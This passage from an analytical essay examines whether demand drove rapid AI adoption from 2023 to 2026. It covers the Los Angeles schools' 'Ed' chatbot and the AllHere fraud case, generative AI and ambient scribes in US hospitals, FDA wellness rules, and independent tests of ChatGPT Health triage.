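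Teachers' demand probably brought the detectors into classrooms sooner, since Turnitin would have had little reason to launch one in April 2023 if nobody had been worried about ChatGPT. It is less clear that demand shortened the universities' own testing, because the detector appeared inside software they already used. They had no launch date to postpone and could only decide whether to switch it off.

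### The Los Angeles chatbot

Los Angeles Unified School District, the second-largest in the United States, asked companies to bid to build an AI assistant called "Ed" in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, Education Week (2024) reported. The $6 million contract went to AllHere, a start-up whose main product was much simpler. It sent parents automated text messages to nudge them about attendance, according to LA School Report.

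Ed was supposed to draw on a student's records in many different systems, answer questions about grades and coming tests in several languages, and draw up a personal plan for each student. In EdSurge's *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (2024), an analyst named Feldstein said that connecting such systems was "the well-known hard part of edtech" and that there was no evidence AllHere had experience of it. He said the job might cost ten times what the company was being paid.

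The Los Angeles Unified School District (LAUSD) piloted its chatbot, Ed, with about 1,000 students. It unveiled Ed on 20 March 2024, opened it to another 55,000 students, roughly a tenth of the total, and planned to offer it to every student by the start of the next school year. A pilot with 1,000 students can show whether they can log in and whether the answers match their records. To find out whether Ed improved marks or attendance, the district would have had to compare students who had it with similar students who did not, over about a school year, but it had planned the full release for about five months after the launch.

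The public enthusiasm came mostly from the leaders of the district and its supplier, AllHere. AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, said the company was delivering "the Superintendent's vision", according to eSchool News (2024). The superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, promoted Ed at education technology conferences that spring and called its ability to know students "unprecedented in American public education", according to LA School Report's *Whistleblower*. Carvalho has denied any personal part in choosing AllHere. The launch would have been a natural occasion to mention any requests from families for a chatbot, but the statements from the district's leaders and the supplier emphasized innovation and being first.

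The main risk with Ed was to students' privacy rather than from wrong answers, since the chatbot used only material from the district and approved learning tools and did not search the internet. Chris Whiteley, a former senior engineering director whom AllHere laid off in April 2024, alleged that the chatbot put students' personal details into every prompt, even where they were irrelevant, shared them with other companies and sent most requests through servers overseas. Whiteley said that district officials never responded to the warnings, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. The district's inspector general later interviewed Whiteley. A technical inspection before launch could have settled whether the allegations were true, without any student using the system.

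About three months after the unveiling, AllHere furloughed nearly all its staff. The district, which had paid about $3 million, shut Ed down. The company filed for bankruptcy that September. LA School Report reported from a bankruptcy hearing that the largest creditor, owed $630,000, was Debra Kerr, a saleswoman with long-standing ties to Carvalho.

In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged Smith-Griffin, the founder of AllHere, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. According to *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), Smith-Griffin told investors in 2021 that the company had earned about $3.7 million the year before, when it had earned about $11,000. The indictment also says Smith-Griffin falsely listed New York City's schools as a customer, a claim investors could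 have checked by phone. Smith-Griffin pleaded not guilty that December (Lee, 2024, *Woman Charged With AI Education Firm Fraud Spending on Wedding*) and by April 2025 was in talks with prosecutors to resolve the case (Law360, *USA v. Smith-Grffin*).

Unlike the case against the founder of the shopping app Nate, these charges concern AllHere's revenue, cash and customers, not what its AI could do. They help explain how a weak company stayed in business long enough to win the contract, but they do not show that investors pressed the district to launch early.

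On 25 February 2026 the FBI searched the home and office of Carvalho, the Los Angeles schools superintendent, and two days later the school board placed Carvalho on paid leave. Carvalho resigned on 21 June, denies wrongdoing and faces no charges, according to the Associated Press' *Los Angeles schools superintendent resigns after FBI search* (2026). Blume (2026) reported in *Carvalho Resigns as L.A. Unified Superintendent Amid Federal Investigation* that law enforcement sources tied the investigation at least partly to Carvalho's dealings with a subcontractor involved in the chatbot.

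The district's haste may have another explanation. In 2013, under an earlier superintendent, it promised an iPad to each of its 650,000 students. According to *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief’s Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026), the rollout was slow, few classes used the tablets much, and the FBI investigated the contracts without bringing charges. A large district with an ambitious leader can evidently buy technology too fast even without excitement about AI.

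### Parents' wishes and the 2026 bans

The clearest recent demand from Los Angeles parents has been for less technology. In response, the school board voted in April 2026 to cap pupils' screen time in class. In September the district blocked generative AI tools on student devices for the 2026–27 school year while it reviewed its rules, and New York City announced a one-year ban for elementary and middle school pupils on the same day. Los Angeles students aged 13 or over had previously been able to use approved tools after a course in digital citizenship (Merod, 2026, *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools*).

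The Los Angeles ban surprised both parents and the school board, according to LAist's *LAUSD students barred from AI use in a surprise to school board* (2026), so it was not a simple response to parents either. Administrators had introduced AI quickly, and they removed it quickly too. Neighbouring Long Beach is moving more slowly and consulting people first. In October it began surveying students and families about AI in class, according to LAist's *LBUSD is evaluating AI use in the classroom* (2026), though their answers will not show whether a tool works.

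According to *Schools are experimenting with AI with little evidence or policy* (Gaines, 2026), teachers use AI to plan lessons and chatbots in some districts comment on students' work, but research on how AI can help students is "extremely limited". One of the better studies, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025), shows why user satisfaction is not enough evidence that a tool helps students learn. In this field experiment, high-school students who practised mathematics with a chatbot did better on the practice problems. Once they had to work without it, those who had used an ordinary chatbot did worse than students who had never had one. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

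A school that judged the ordinary chatbot by its popularity, or by marks on the practice problems, would have considered it a success. The Twente volunteers made a similar mistake about Proctorio. About three-quarters of them thought it was a suitable option for remote exams, and most expected it to prevent cheating, although it had caught none of the cheaters among them. In both cases, users could not themselves make the comparison that revealed the problem, which for the chatbot required an exam taken without it.

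Casap argued in *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?* (October 2026) that blanket bans could deprive children of early help with reading, and gave the example of an AI reading test made by Amira Learning. New Mexico adopted the test in 2025, seven years after a court ordered the state to do better for its most underserved students. The state bought it because it had a legal duty to improve results, which has little to do with wanting to look modern. Casap's argument is strong against a rule that treats every AI product alike, but weaker against a pause on general-purpose chatbots, because the experiment by Bastani and colleagues gives a specific reason to test those first.

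Suppliers may not let districts pause for long. In November 2026 Google announced that schools could use its search engine only if they opted in to AI, and the Los Angeles school district said it was reviewing the change (Yu, 2026, *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?*). A district that agreed would be giving its students AI to keep a search engine, regardless of what parents had told the school board.

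## Generative AI in hospitals, 2023 to 2026

Google's new terms pressured Los Angeles schools to accept AI from a supplier they already relied on. American hospitals similarly rely on the companies that supply their electronic records, and most hospitals now use generative AI.

### How fast it spread

Everson and colleagues estimated from a survey of 2,174 hospitals that 31.5% of US hospitals used generative AI built into their electronic records in 2024. Another 24.7% planned to start within a year. If all of those hospitals, and no others, had done so, the share would have reached about 56% in 2025. Richwine and colleagues found 61% in the next year's survey.

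The 80.1% that Chen and Yan reported also comes from the 2025 survey, but it includes generative AI outside the record system, such as a stand-alone chatbot. In their sample, 61.1% of hospitals used generative AI both inside and outside the records, 8.5% only inside and 10.5% only outside. Chen and Yan left out hospitals that did not know whether they used it. Richwine and colleagues, who counted those hospitals as non-users and weighted the answers to represent hospitals that had not replied, put any use at 77%. On the matching measure, use nearly doubled in a year, whereas comparing 31.5% with 80.1% would suggest that it grew two and a half times.

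Even so, Richwine and colleagues note that generative AI spread faster than electronic records did between 2011 and 2014, when large federal incentives supported their adoption. These figures don't measure how heavily a hospital uses AI, so a hospital where ten doctors are trying an AI scribe counts the same as one where every doctor has it.

How hospitals use generative AI gives a first clue about demand. In 2025, 73% used ambient scribes, 45% used AI to suggest billing codes from patients' charts, 42% used it to write messages to patients, and 32% used it to run a chatbot for patients. If patients were driving adoption, we would expect chatbots to be more common, because they are the only one of the four tools that patients operate themselves. But some hospitals may have held back out of caution, because a chatbot's mistakes reach patients without a clinician reviewing them first.

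### Whether careful hospitals moved first

If hospitals adopted generative AI hastily, those that seldom tested their software should have been among the first to adopt it. Everson and colleagues could check this for the 1,752 hospitals that used predictive models by counting how many of three kinds of local evaluation (accuracy, bias and monitoring after launch) each hospital applied to most or all of its models.

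| Checks applied to most or all predictive AI | Share of these hospitals | Already used generative AI | Planned to within a year | Later, no plans or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 28.2% | 19.4% | 52.3% |
| One | 9.7% | 61.1% | 17.6% | 21.3% |
| Two | 11.0% | 55.0% | 21.1% | 23.8% |
| All three | 46.7% | 40.2% | 40.2% | 19.6% |

Hospitals that did no checks mostly held back from using generative AI, and those that did one check were the earliest adopters. About 80% of hospitals were using it or planning to within a year, both among those that did one check and among those that did all three, but more of those that did all three were still planning. After adjusting for size, ownership, record supplier and other factors, Everson and colleagues found that among hospitals using or planning to use generative AI, those that did all three checks were 12.1 percentage points less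 likely to have started than those that did one (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 19.6).

The table's figures suggest that the thorough hospitals wanted more evidence before going ahead. That would be healthy caution, but it describes less than half of the hospitals in the table. The table also implies that about 47% of the hospitals already using generative AI did all three checks on their predictive models and about 23% did none.

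The survey did not cover whether anyone had tested the generative AI itself. A hospital could run every check on its sepsis alert and then turn on an AI scribe without any. "None" also includes hospitals that checked some of their models but not most, so it does not necessarily mean that a hospital did no testing. Because each hospital answered only once, the survey cannot show that careful testing caused the later start.

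### Local rivals and hospital systems

Chen and Yan measured competition for patients with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is higher where patients have fewer alternatives. They squared each hospital's share of inpatient admissions in its region, added up the squares and multiplied by 10,000. A region with 20 equal hospitals scores 500, and a region with two equal hospitals scores 5,000. Chen and Yan treated scores under 1,000 as low concentration and scores over 1,800 as high.

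Any use of generative AI was about equally common at both ends of the scale. Two other results reached statistical significance. Hospitals in highly concentrated markets were 6.7 percentage points more likely to use generative AI both inside and outside their records (interval 0.2 to 13.2), the opposite of what Chen and Yan had expected. Hospitals in moderately concentrated markets used both the record supplier's tool and another one for slightly fewer generative functions (0.20 fewer, interval 0.01 to 0.39). Chen and Yan made 20 adjusted comparisons of this kind, and about one of them would look significant by chance alone.

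Belonging to a hospital system made a much larger difference. Members were 31 to 40 percentage points more likely than independent hospitals to use each type of AI both inside and outside their records. Chen and Yan suggest that shared staff, purchasing and oversight make AI easier to introduce. If one head office buys software for dozens of hospitals, patients in any one town have little influence over the decision.

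The index is an imperfect measure of competition. It counts inpatients, while doctors use scribes largely in outpatient clinics, and it treats two hospitals with the same owner as rivals. It also doesn't measure the pressure that the American Hospital Association described, in which a chief executive worries about what hospitals elsewhere in the country have bought. Chen and Yan's results are therefore good evidence that local competition for patients was not the main cause, but weak evidence on whether hospitals were imitating one another.

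### Owners and investors

If investors are pushing for AI, investor-owned hospitals should lead in adopting it. In *Private equity ownership and artificial intelligence adoption by hospitals*, Friebel, Arnold and colleagues (2026) estimated that 33.3% of hospitals owned by private-equity firms had adopted AI in 2024, compared with 32.4% of non-profit and government hospitals and 8.8% of other for-profit hospitals. These estimates adjust for size, location and other characteristics. Investor pressure does not explain this pattern well, because non-profit and government hospitals adopted AI about as often as private-equity ones and far more often than other for-profit hospitals.

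These figures cover any kind of AI that a hospital had fully integrated into at least one area of its work, so they are not comparable with the figures for generative AI. Only 70 private-equity hospitals and 105 other for-profit hospitals answered the questions, and 22 of the first group and nine of the second had adopted AI. Hospitals with the same owner also tend to make the same choices. In an analysis that allowed for this, the gap between the two groups was 19.6 points, with an interval from −2.8 to 42.1, so there may be no gap.

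For-profit hospitals seem to have adopted generative AI later than others. Everson and colleagues found that only 6.5% of them had it in their records in 2024, but 51.4% planned to have it within a year. By 2025, Richwine and colleagues found them about as likely as government hospitals to use generative AI. But among hospitals that used AI, for-profit ones applied it to about four fewer tasks.

### The company that supplies the records

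A hospital's electronic health record system predicts its use of generative AI far better than the number of competitors it has. Epic's customers were about 20 percentage points more likely to use generative AI than other hospitals. Among hospitals with predictive models in 2024, 47.7% of those that got some of their models from their record supplier already used generative AI, compared with 12.1% of those that got none from that supplier.

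Vendor push is strongest for tools that work inside patient records. Of the hospitals that used AI to write messages to patients in 2025, 77% relied solely on their record supplier's tool, as did 67% of those that used AI for discharge summaries. But 83% of hospitals with a chatbot for patients got it only from other sources, and 85% of all hospitals using generative AI had at least one tool from an outside company. Bundling AI tools with record systems therefore explains some of their spread, but other causes may also matter.

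A hospital's electronic records supplier can affect how easily it installs an AI tool, even when another company makes the tool. *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* describes a university health system whose doctors used Epic's mobile app to open a scribe made by Abridge. A hospital without Epic might have found the same scribe harder to install.

### What hospital staff and an investor say

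In Goerss and colleagues' European interview study, some hospitals wanted AI because it made them look modern. This is the closest these studies come to showing a hospital acting on what it thinks outsiders expect. But interviewees said that buying AI was slow, commonly taking many months and sometimes more than a year, and that it often depended on one motivated doctor. The wish to look modern did not lead to a quick launch in these hospitals, though the interviews concerned AI for diagnosis and most took place before AI scribes were common.

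A hospital can take its time buying an AI tool and still deploy it untested. One radiologist said it was not their job to question the certified tools in daily use ("That's for other people to do") and assumed that someone responsible had checked every program on the desktop. Goerss and colleagues call this a dangerous gap in responsibility, because they think current certification rules suit AI poorly and leave users to control quality.

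Ali, Prikshat and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI adoption in healthcare organisations*, interviewed 29 experts in several countries about predictive AI. They identified six conditions that influence adoption, including money, data quality and uncertainty over who bears the risk. Patient demand was not among them. Most of the experts held senior positions, so they may have heard less from patients than nurses or receptionists do.

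Vineeta Agarwala, a doctor and a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, took the opposite view. Fierce Healthcare's *Economic pressure, consumer behavior will push providers to speed up AI adoption* reported Agarwala's argument that consumers' behaviour drives adoption and that hospitals will have to catch up with patients who already use chatbots. The article cited a survey in which 35% of Americans said they had used AI to research a health concern.

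That figure shows people using AI on their own but does not show them choosing a hospital for its AI. Agarwala also predicted that financial pressure would leave very few hospitals without AI, which is a different explanation for adoption. The forecast could still prove right for chatbots, where patients' habits have changed most.

Agarwala's argument about caution is stronger. Agarwala gives the example of a pregnant woman who has a question at 10 pm on a Friday, when nobody at the hospital is available to answer. An imperfect chatbot should then be compared with no answer at all. The argument is weaker for an AI scribe, because without one the doctor would still write a note.

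### Who wanted ambient scribes

Clinicians were the main source of demand for scribes. At the university health system that used Abridge, 31 doctors tried the scribe for two months from July 2024. The system then offered it to all its primary and specialty care doctors in four waves between October 2024 and January 2025, and added others who asked for it. Each doctor decided whether to use it.

Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, describe similar demand at the University of Wisconsin. They interviewed ten clinicians from their trial, and nearly all said they would be disappointed or would consider leaving if the hospital took the AI scribe away. Managers have good reason to take such responses seriously when doctors are hard to replace.

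Enthusiasm varied more than these accounts suggest. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which doctors with access to a scribe used it in only about a third of their visits. In one emergency department covered by the review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, staff used a scribe in 11.2% of eligible visits, and the top tenth of users accounted for 70.5% of that use.

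Patients accepted AI scribes, but this is weaker evidence of demand than asking for them. In Wisconsin, 22 patients refused, or fewer than one in 1,000. Researchers there invited 856 patients to interviews about the experience, and 20 took part. Those patients found their clinicians more attentive and the explanations clearer, although people who agree to an interview may be more favourable than the rest.

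Cost was also a factor. Wisconsin had been paying for remote human scribes, and after the trial the number of clinicians who used them fell from 250 to 35, which cut costs by $4.4 million. By January 2026, Wisconsin had extended the AI scribe to 556 clinicians and was aiming for 800.

### What the trials found

Most hospitals had AI scribes before anyone had published a randomised trial of them. A survey that ended in October 2025 found them in 73% of hospitals. The results of a UCLA Health trial appeared that November, and UCLA Health called it the first randomised test of whether scribes work as promised.

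In a two-month trial that began in November 2024, UCLA randomly assigned 238 doctors to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival product called Nabla, or neither. According to the trial's registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah, UCLA already expected to introduce the chosen scribe everywhere in spring 2025. The trial was therefore more likely to affect which scribe UCLA bought than whether it bought one. Researchers in Wisconsin randomly assigned 66 clinicians to start using Abridge on one of three dates, and over 24 weeks compared those who had started with those still waiting.

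These trials were quick, and clinicians' eagerness made it easier to find volunteers. Even a hospital that badly wanted a scribe could have tested it first, as these two did. But *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review from August 2026, found only these two randomised trials among 13 studies of scribes.

Other studies compared adopters with colleagues or with their own earlier records. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* summarises the largest, which followed 8,581 clinicians at five academic institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted an AI scribe. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports a pilot in a single medical group.

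| Study | Comparison | Change in time spent on notes |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA, Nabla | Random assignment, against no AI scribe | 9.5% less (1.8% to 17.2% less) |
| UCLA, DAX Copilot | Random assignment, against no AI scribe | 1.7% less (9.4% less to 5.9% more) |
| Wisconsin, Abridge | Random start dates | About 20 minutes less a day (15 to 26) |
| Five academic institutions | Adopters against colleagues | 16 minutes less per eight scheduled hours (14 to 18) |
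| One medical group | Frequent users, before and after | 13.6 minutes less a day |

Scribes probably save a modest amount of time, though not every product does so in every setting. The UCLA figures average over all visits, so they may understate how much time a scribe saves when a doctor uses it. Doctors used Nabla in 29.5% of visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, and they were otherwise typical, notes took about a third less time in them.

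Doctors tend to think AI scribes save them more time than record-system data show. In the single medical group, most reported saving hours a week outside clinic time, while frequent users saved a little over an hour a week on notes according to the record system (13.6 minutes a day over five days). The two measures cover different people and tasks, so they should not match exactly. But a hospital that judges a scribe by asking its users will probably overestimate the benefit.

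The benefit also depends on what the AI scribe replaces. In a pilot in one emergency department, doctors spent 4.3 minutes on an adult patient's note with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human scribe. A hospital that replaces human scribes with software, as Wisconsin largely did, might save money while its doctors do more of the writing.

The results on burnout are more encouraging but harder to interpret. In Wisconsin, the burnout score fell by 0.44 points on a scale from 1 to 5. At UCLA, doctors with either scribe reported less exhaustion, and DAX Copilot lowered their reported workload by about 40 points out of 400 although it saved no measurable time. A researcher quoted by Mass General Brigham, one of the institutions in the five-site study, doubted that such small time savings could fully explain changes in burnout.

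This could be because doctors were relieved of typing while listening, or because they hoped the scribe would help. Doctors in these trials knew whether they had a scribe, so those who wanted one may have rated their work more favorably if they got it and less favorably if they had to wait.

Studies without a comparison group provide even weaker evidence. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days, but the study did not track similar clinicians without a scribe. The single medical group found no significant change. The 2026 review pooled the studies and could not rule out that the next hospital to introduce a scribe would see no effect on burnout.

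### Errors, and what nobody has measured for patients

In UCLA's trial of AI scribes, doctors said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", and the trial recorded one mild adverse event. With 238 doctors and two months of visits, the trial could detect a change in doctors' time or mood, but it was too small to show whether scribes cause rare serious harm.

A doctor's review of the draft is the main safeguard, and its strength is uncertain. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports that clinicians in an Australian hospital's 16-week pilot accepted 58% of drafts unchanged, and that researchers found some invented or incorrect content. The percentage alone does not show whether most of those drafts needed no correction or busy clinicians had stopped looking closely.

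Small error rates matter when software is used in millions of consultations. Abridge expected its software to cover nearly 100 million a year, and Fierce Healthcare cited an analysis in which the company's checking system caught 97% of invented content. If, for illustration, one draft in ten contained an invented statement, the system would catch about 9.7 million of these drafts a year and about 300,000 would still reach a doctor. Hospitals can seldom verify such accuracy figures, and Texas has taken action against another supplier, Pieces, over similar claims.

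Omissions may be harder to catch than false statements, because the doctor has to remember a symptom that isn't in the draft. If the doctor misses the omission, it may mislead the next doctor who relies on the note. Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, reports that the few existing error analyses found frequent omissions, and that accuracy fell as consultations became more complex.

A local test can also go out of date. Afshar and Baumann point out that the supplier can change a scribe at any time without telling the hospital, so the version in use in week 15 may differ from the one in week 2. Wisconsin responded by checking its usage and documentation figures every two weeks for sudden shifts. Few hospitals are probably doing the same if a third of those with predictive models do not routinely check even those models.

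Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026), in *AI Scribes*, argue that adoption ran "well ahead of robust evidence" and that scribes largely avoided regulation. They say the urgent question is whether scribes are safe, and that answering it requires comparing outcomes for patients with AI notes and patients with other notes. Neither randomised trial had patients' health as its main outcome. By the definition used here, a scribe may not need an outcome trial before routine use if a doctor reads its drafts carefully, but nobody has shown that doctors reliably do this.

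Ekstrom examined six published evaluations of AI scribes in routine use. None measured communication between patients and clinicians with an established questionnaire, systematically compared how well AI and human notes kept the patient's story, or reported results by language and ethnic group. Hospitals may have done some of this privately. Ekstrom suggests adding a standard patient survey to launches already under way, which would cost far less than a new trial.

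The gap is widest for patients who speak little English. In the Wisconsin trial, 98.1% of patients preferred English, and in the emergency department with low uptake, clinicians mostly used the scribe for less urgent visits without an interpreter. Speech-recognition software, which scribes depend on, makes more mistakes with some racial and dialect groups. A hospital that serves many patients who speak little English has almost no published evidence to go on, and would have to run its own test to learn how well a scribe records what they say.

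## Health chatbots and wearables sold directly to the public, 2023 to 2026

People decide for themselves whether to ask a chatbot about a rash or buy a wristband that estimates their blood pressure, whereas hospitals choose AI scribes on their patients' behalf. Demand should therefore affect chatbots and wearables most directly.

### Who asks chatbots about health, and why

A poll by KFF, a health policy research group, found that 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year (*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*, 2026). More adults had asked about physical health (29%) than mental health (16%). TechTarget's *Healthcare cost pressures lead patients to use AI for health info* reported a later KFF poll in which 29% of adults used AI for health information, up from 17% two years earlier.

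Pew's survey of June 2026 found a similar total, with 34% of adults using chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 2026). Pew asked only chatbot users whether they had used chatbots to work out what was causing their symptoms, and half said they had. Chatbot users made up 51% of adults in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), so about 25% of all adults had used chatbots this way.

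Americans are divided about AI, which partly explains how these figures fit with their strong wariness of doctors who use ChatGPT. Of the adults who feel more excited than concerned about AI, 60% use chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who feel more concerned.

In KFF's poll, 65% of people who used AI for health said a major reason was to get information or support quickly, and 41% wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional. Fewer said a major reason was that they couldn't afford care (19%) or couldn't get an appointment or a regular doctor (18%). Since 32% of adults used AI for health, about 6% of all adults did so with cost as a major reason. Among users with incomes under $40,000, 32% cited cost.

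Upper-income adults still use chatbots for health more often than lower-income adults, at 48% versus 28% according to Kikuchi and colleagues. The two surveys are consistent if richer people mostly consult a chatbot as well as a doctor, while poorer people more often consult a chatbot instead of a doctor.

KFF found that 42% of users who asked about physical health did not follow up with a professional, and neither did 58% of those who asked about mental health. These groups make up roughly 12% and 9% of all adults. Someone with a cold may not need a doctor, so these figures probably overstate how much necessary care people missed.

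### When a health product counts as a medical device

Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress excluded from this definition software that is meant to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA's policy is also not to examine whether other low-risk "general wellness" products are devices.

The current version of that policy is the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), issued on 6 January 2026. To qualify, a product must be intended only for general wellness and must be low risk, which rules out anything that pierces the skin, sits inside the body or could cause harm without specific safety rules, as a laser could. Whether a product counts as intended only for general wellness depends heavily on what its maker claims.

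| Claim that suits a wellness product | Claim that makes it a medical device |
|---|---|
| Helps users relax or manage stress | Helps treat an anxiety disorder |
| Helps users keep a healthy weight | Diagnoses or treats obesity |
| Tracks calories, which may help people live well with high blood pressure | Screens for or monitors high blood pressure |

The same breathing app could fall in either column of the first row, depending on what its maker says about it.

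The January guidance widened the wellness category. A wearable that estimates blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen levels through the skin can now qualify if it is not meant for diagnosis and does not prompt users to take a specific medical step. Numbers that look like clinical readings must be validated, but the manufacturer's own tests can be enough. The product may suggest that seeing a professional could help, but it may not name a disease or call a reading abnormal, even if it detects dangerously high blood pressure.

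Wellness products avoid the 510(k) process, and the FDA also does not enforce for them the rules that require device makers to report injuries and malfunctions. Without those reports, it is harder to learn from early use in the way Gans described. The FDA says that coverage under the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

The regulatory status of chatbots is less clear. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) noted that the new guidance does not specifically address products that use AI, and the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper did not settle which generative tools count as devices. In practice, a company can call its chatbot a source of information, say that it does not diagnose, and release it to millions of people without showing the FDA any evidence.

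FDA commissioner Marty Makary cited how many people already used such products as a reason to leave them alone. "We're not going to outrun that lion," Makary said of ChatGPT and Google, according to Pharmaceutical Executive (2026), but added that the agency would still guard against major safety concerns. Demand seems to have affected the regulator as well as the companies, since hundreds of millions of people had adopted chatbots before anyone decided whether to review them.

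### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, the day after the FDA issued its guidance. The feature lets people connect medical records and fitness apps to ChatGPT, which uses them in its answers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) cited demand, reporting that more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness and that people had shared "countless stories" of using it to make sense of their care.

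OpenAI also had a business motive. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) reported that the company had hired two executives to lead its healthcare work five months earlier and had been preparing for about two years, so the launch does not look like a sudden response to customers.

Despite the demand, OpenAI released Health in ChatGPT in stages. It started with a small group from a waiting list and planned to include all users "in the coming weeks", but the wide US release came in July. By then, 300 million people were asking ChatGPT about health each week, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. More than 70% of the early users had kept asking their health questions in the ordinary chat window, so OpenAI changed the design so that ChatGPT could use connected records in any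 conversation.

That behaviour complicates the fourth link in the claim, that the supplier would have tested for longer without the demand. If OpenAI had held back the health feature for another year of trials, people would have kept asking ChatGPT the same questions and could still have acted on its untested advice, though their medical records would have stayed out of the system.

OpenAI tested its models before launch. More than 260 doctors rated answers over two years, and the company scored its model with HealthBench, a set of health questions with marking criteria written by doctors. The launch announcement reported no trial of what users did with the advice.

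The first independent test of ChatGPT Health came out in February 2026. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, wrote 60 cases and ran each under 16 conditions, such as a patient who played down the symptoms or had no insurance, for a total of 960 runs. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reported that the tool recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes but gave advice that was not urgent enough in more than half of the cases that doctors considered emergencies. In one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. *CARE-Bench* (2026) gives the rate as 51.6% and adds that the tool was too cautious in 64.8% of the cases that patients could have managed at home.

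Those rates may not apply to ordinary conversations. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five leading models on 17 scenarios, using both the Mount Sinai test's rigid format and messages written as a patient might write them. Changing the output format alone could move a model's result on a single case from 0% to 100%. The paper argues that the format is part of what such a test measures, but it does not conclude that natural conversation solves the problem.

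OpenAI's figures are very different from Mount Sinai's. In July, Ashley Alexander, its vice-president for health products, said the latest models told people to seek emergency care more than 99% of the time when they needed it, and avoided doing so unnecessarily 99% of the time. These models were newer than the one Mount Sinai had tested, and OpenAI used its own test cases.

Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot about worrying symptoms and 100 of them have an emergency. At OpenAI's rates, the chatbot would miss one emergency and send 198 people to hospital, half of them unnecessarily. At Mount Sinai's rate, it would miss about 52 emergencies. Nobody can tell how dangerous the product is without knowing which is closer to the rate in real use.

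The number of people using the health feature itself is also unclear. Mount Sinai said in a release that 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT Health within weeks of its launch. But Axios had published the 40 million figure two days before the launch, in *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), so it almost certainly counts everyone who asks ChatGPT health questions.

### A trial with people instead of written cases

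A chatbot tested on written cases gets all the facts at once, while real users decide what to mention. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what difference this makes by randomly assigning 1,298 UK adults to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Each participant read a scenario, listed the conditions that might explain it, and chose one of five actions ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

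When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. Participants without a chatbot chose the right action about as often as those with one, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

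The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information. The models usually mentioned a relevant condition at some point, but users often did not include it in their final answer. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

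These results come from older models, and the participants were not ill. A person in pain may describe the symptoms better than someone reading a script, or may panic and describe them worse. Newer models may ask better questions. But in the trial, neither scores on medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how well people did with the models. A company could therefore sell a chatbot that passes both kinds of test and still does not help its users.

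Bean and colleagues recommend testing with real users before release. OpenAI's launch announcement did not report a trial like theirs. A shortage of participants cannot explain this, because 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health, far more than such a trial enrolls.

### Chatbots and mental health

People seem most likely to use a chatbot in place of a professional for help with their mental health. KFF found that 28% of adults under 30 had asked AI about their mental health, compared with 8% of those aged 50 or over. The share was 30% among people without health insurance and 14% among people with it.

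In a Pew Research Center survey, 36% of adults thought chatbots did more harm than good to people seeking support for depression, 17% thought they did more good than harm, and 33% were unsure. With so many unsure, a well-publicised trial could change the balance either way.

A common safeguard is to recommend a professional. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined language models' answers to questions about mental health treatment. When the person asking was a patient interested in therapy, 96.1% of 2,337 answers advised consulting a professional. But most people in KFF's poll who asked AI about their mental health did not follow up with a professional. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the audit used written prompts and the poll asked people about their own behaviour. Still, the advice does little for people who turned to a chatbot because a therapist cost too much.

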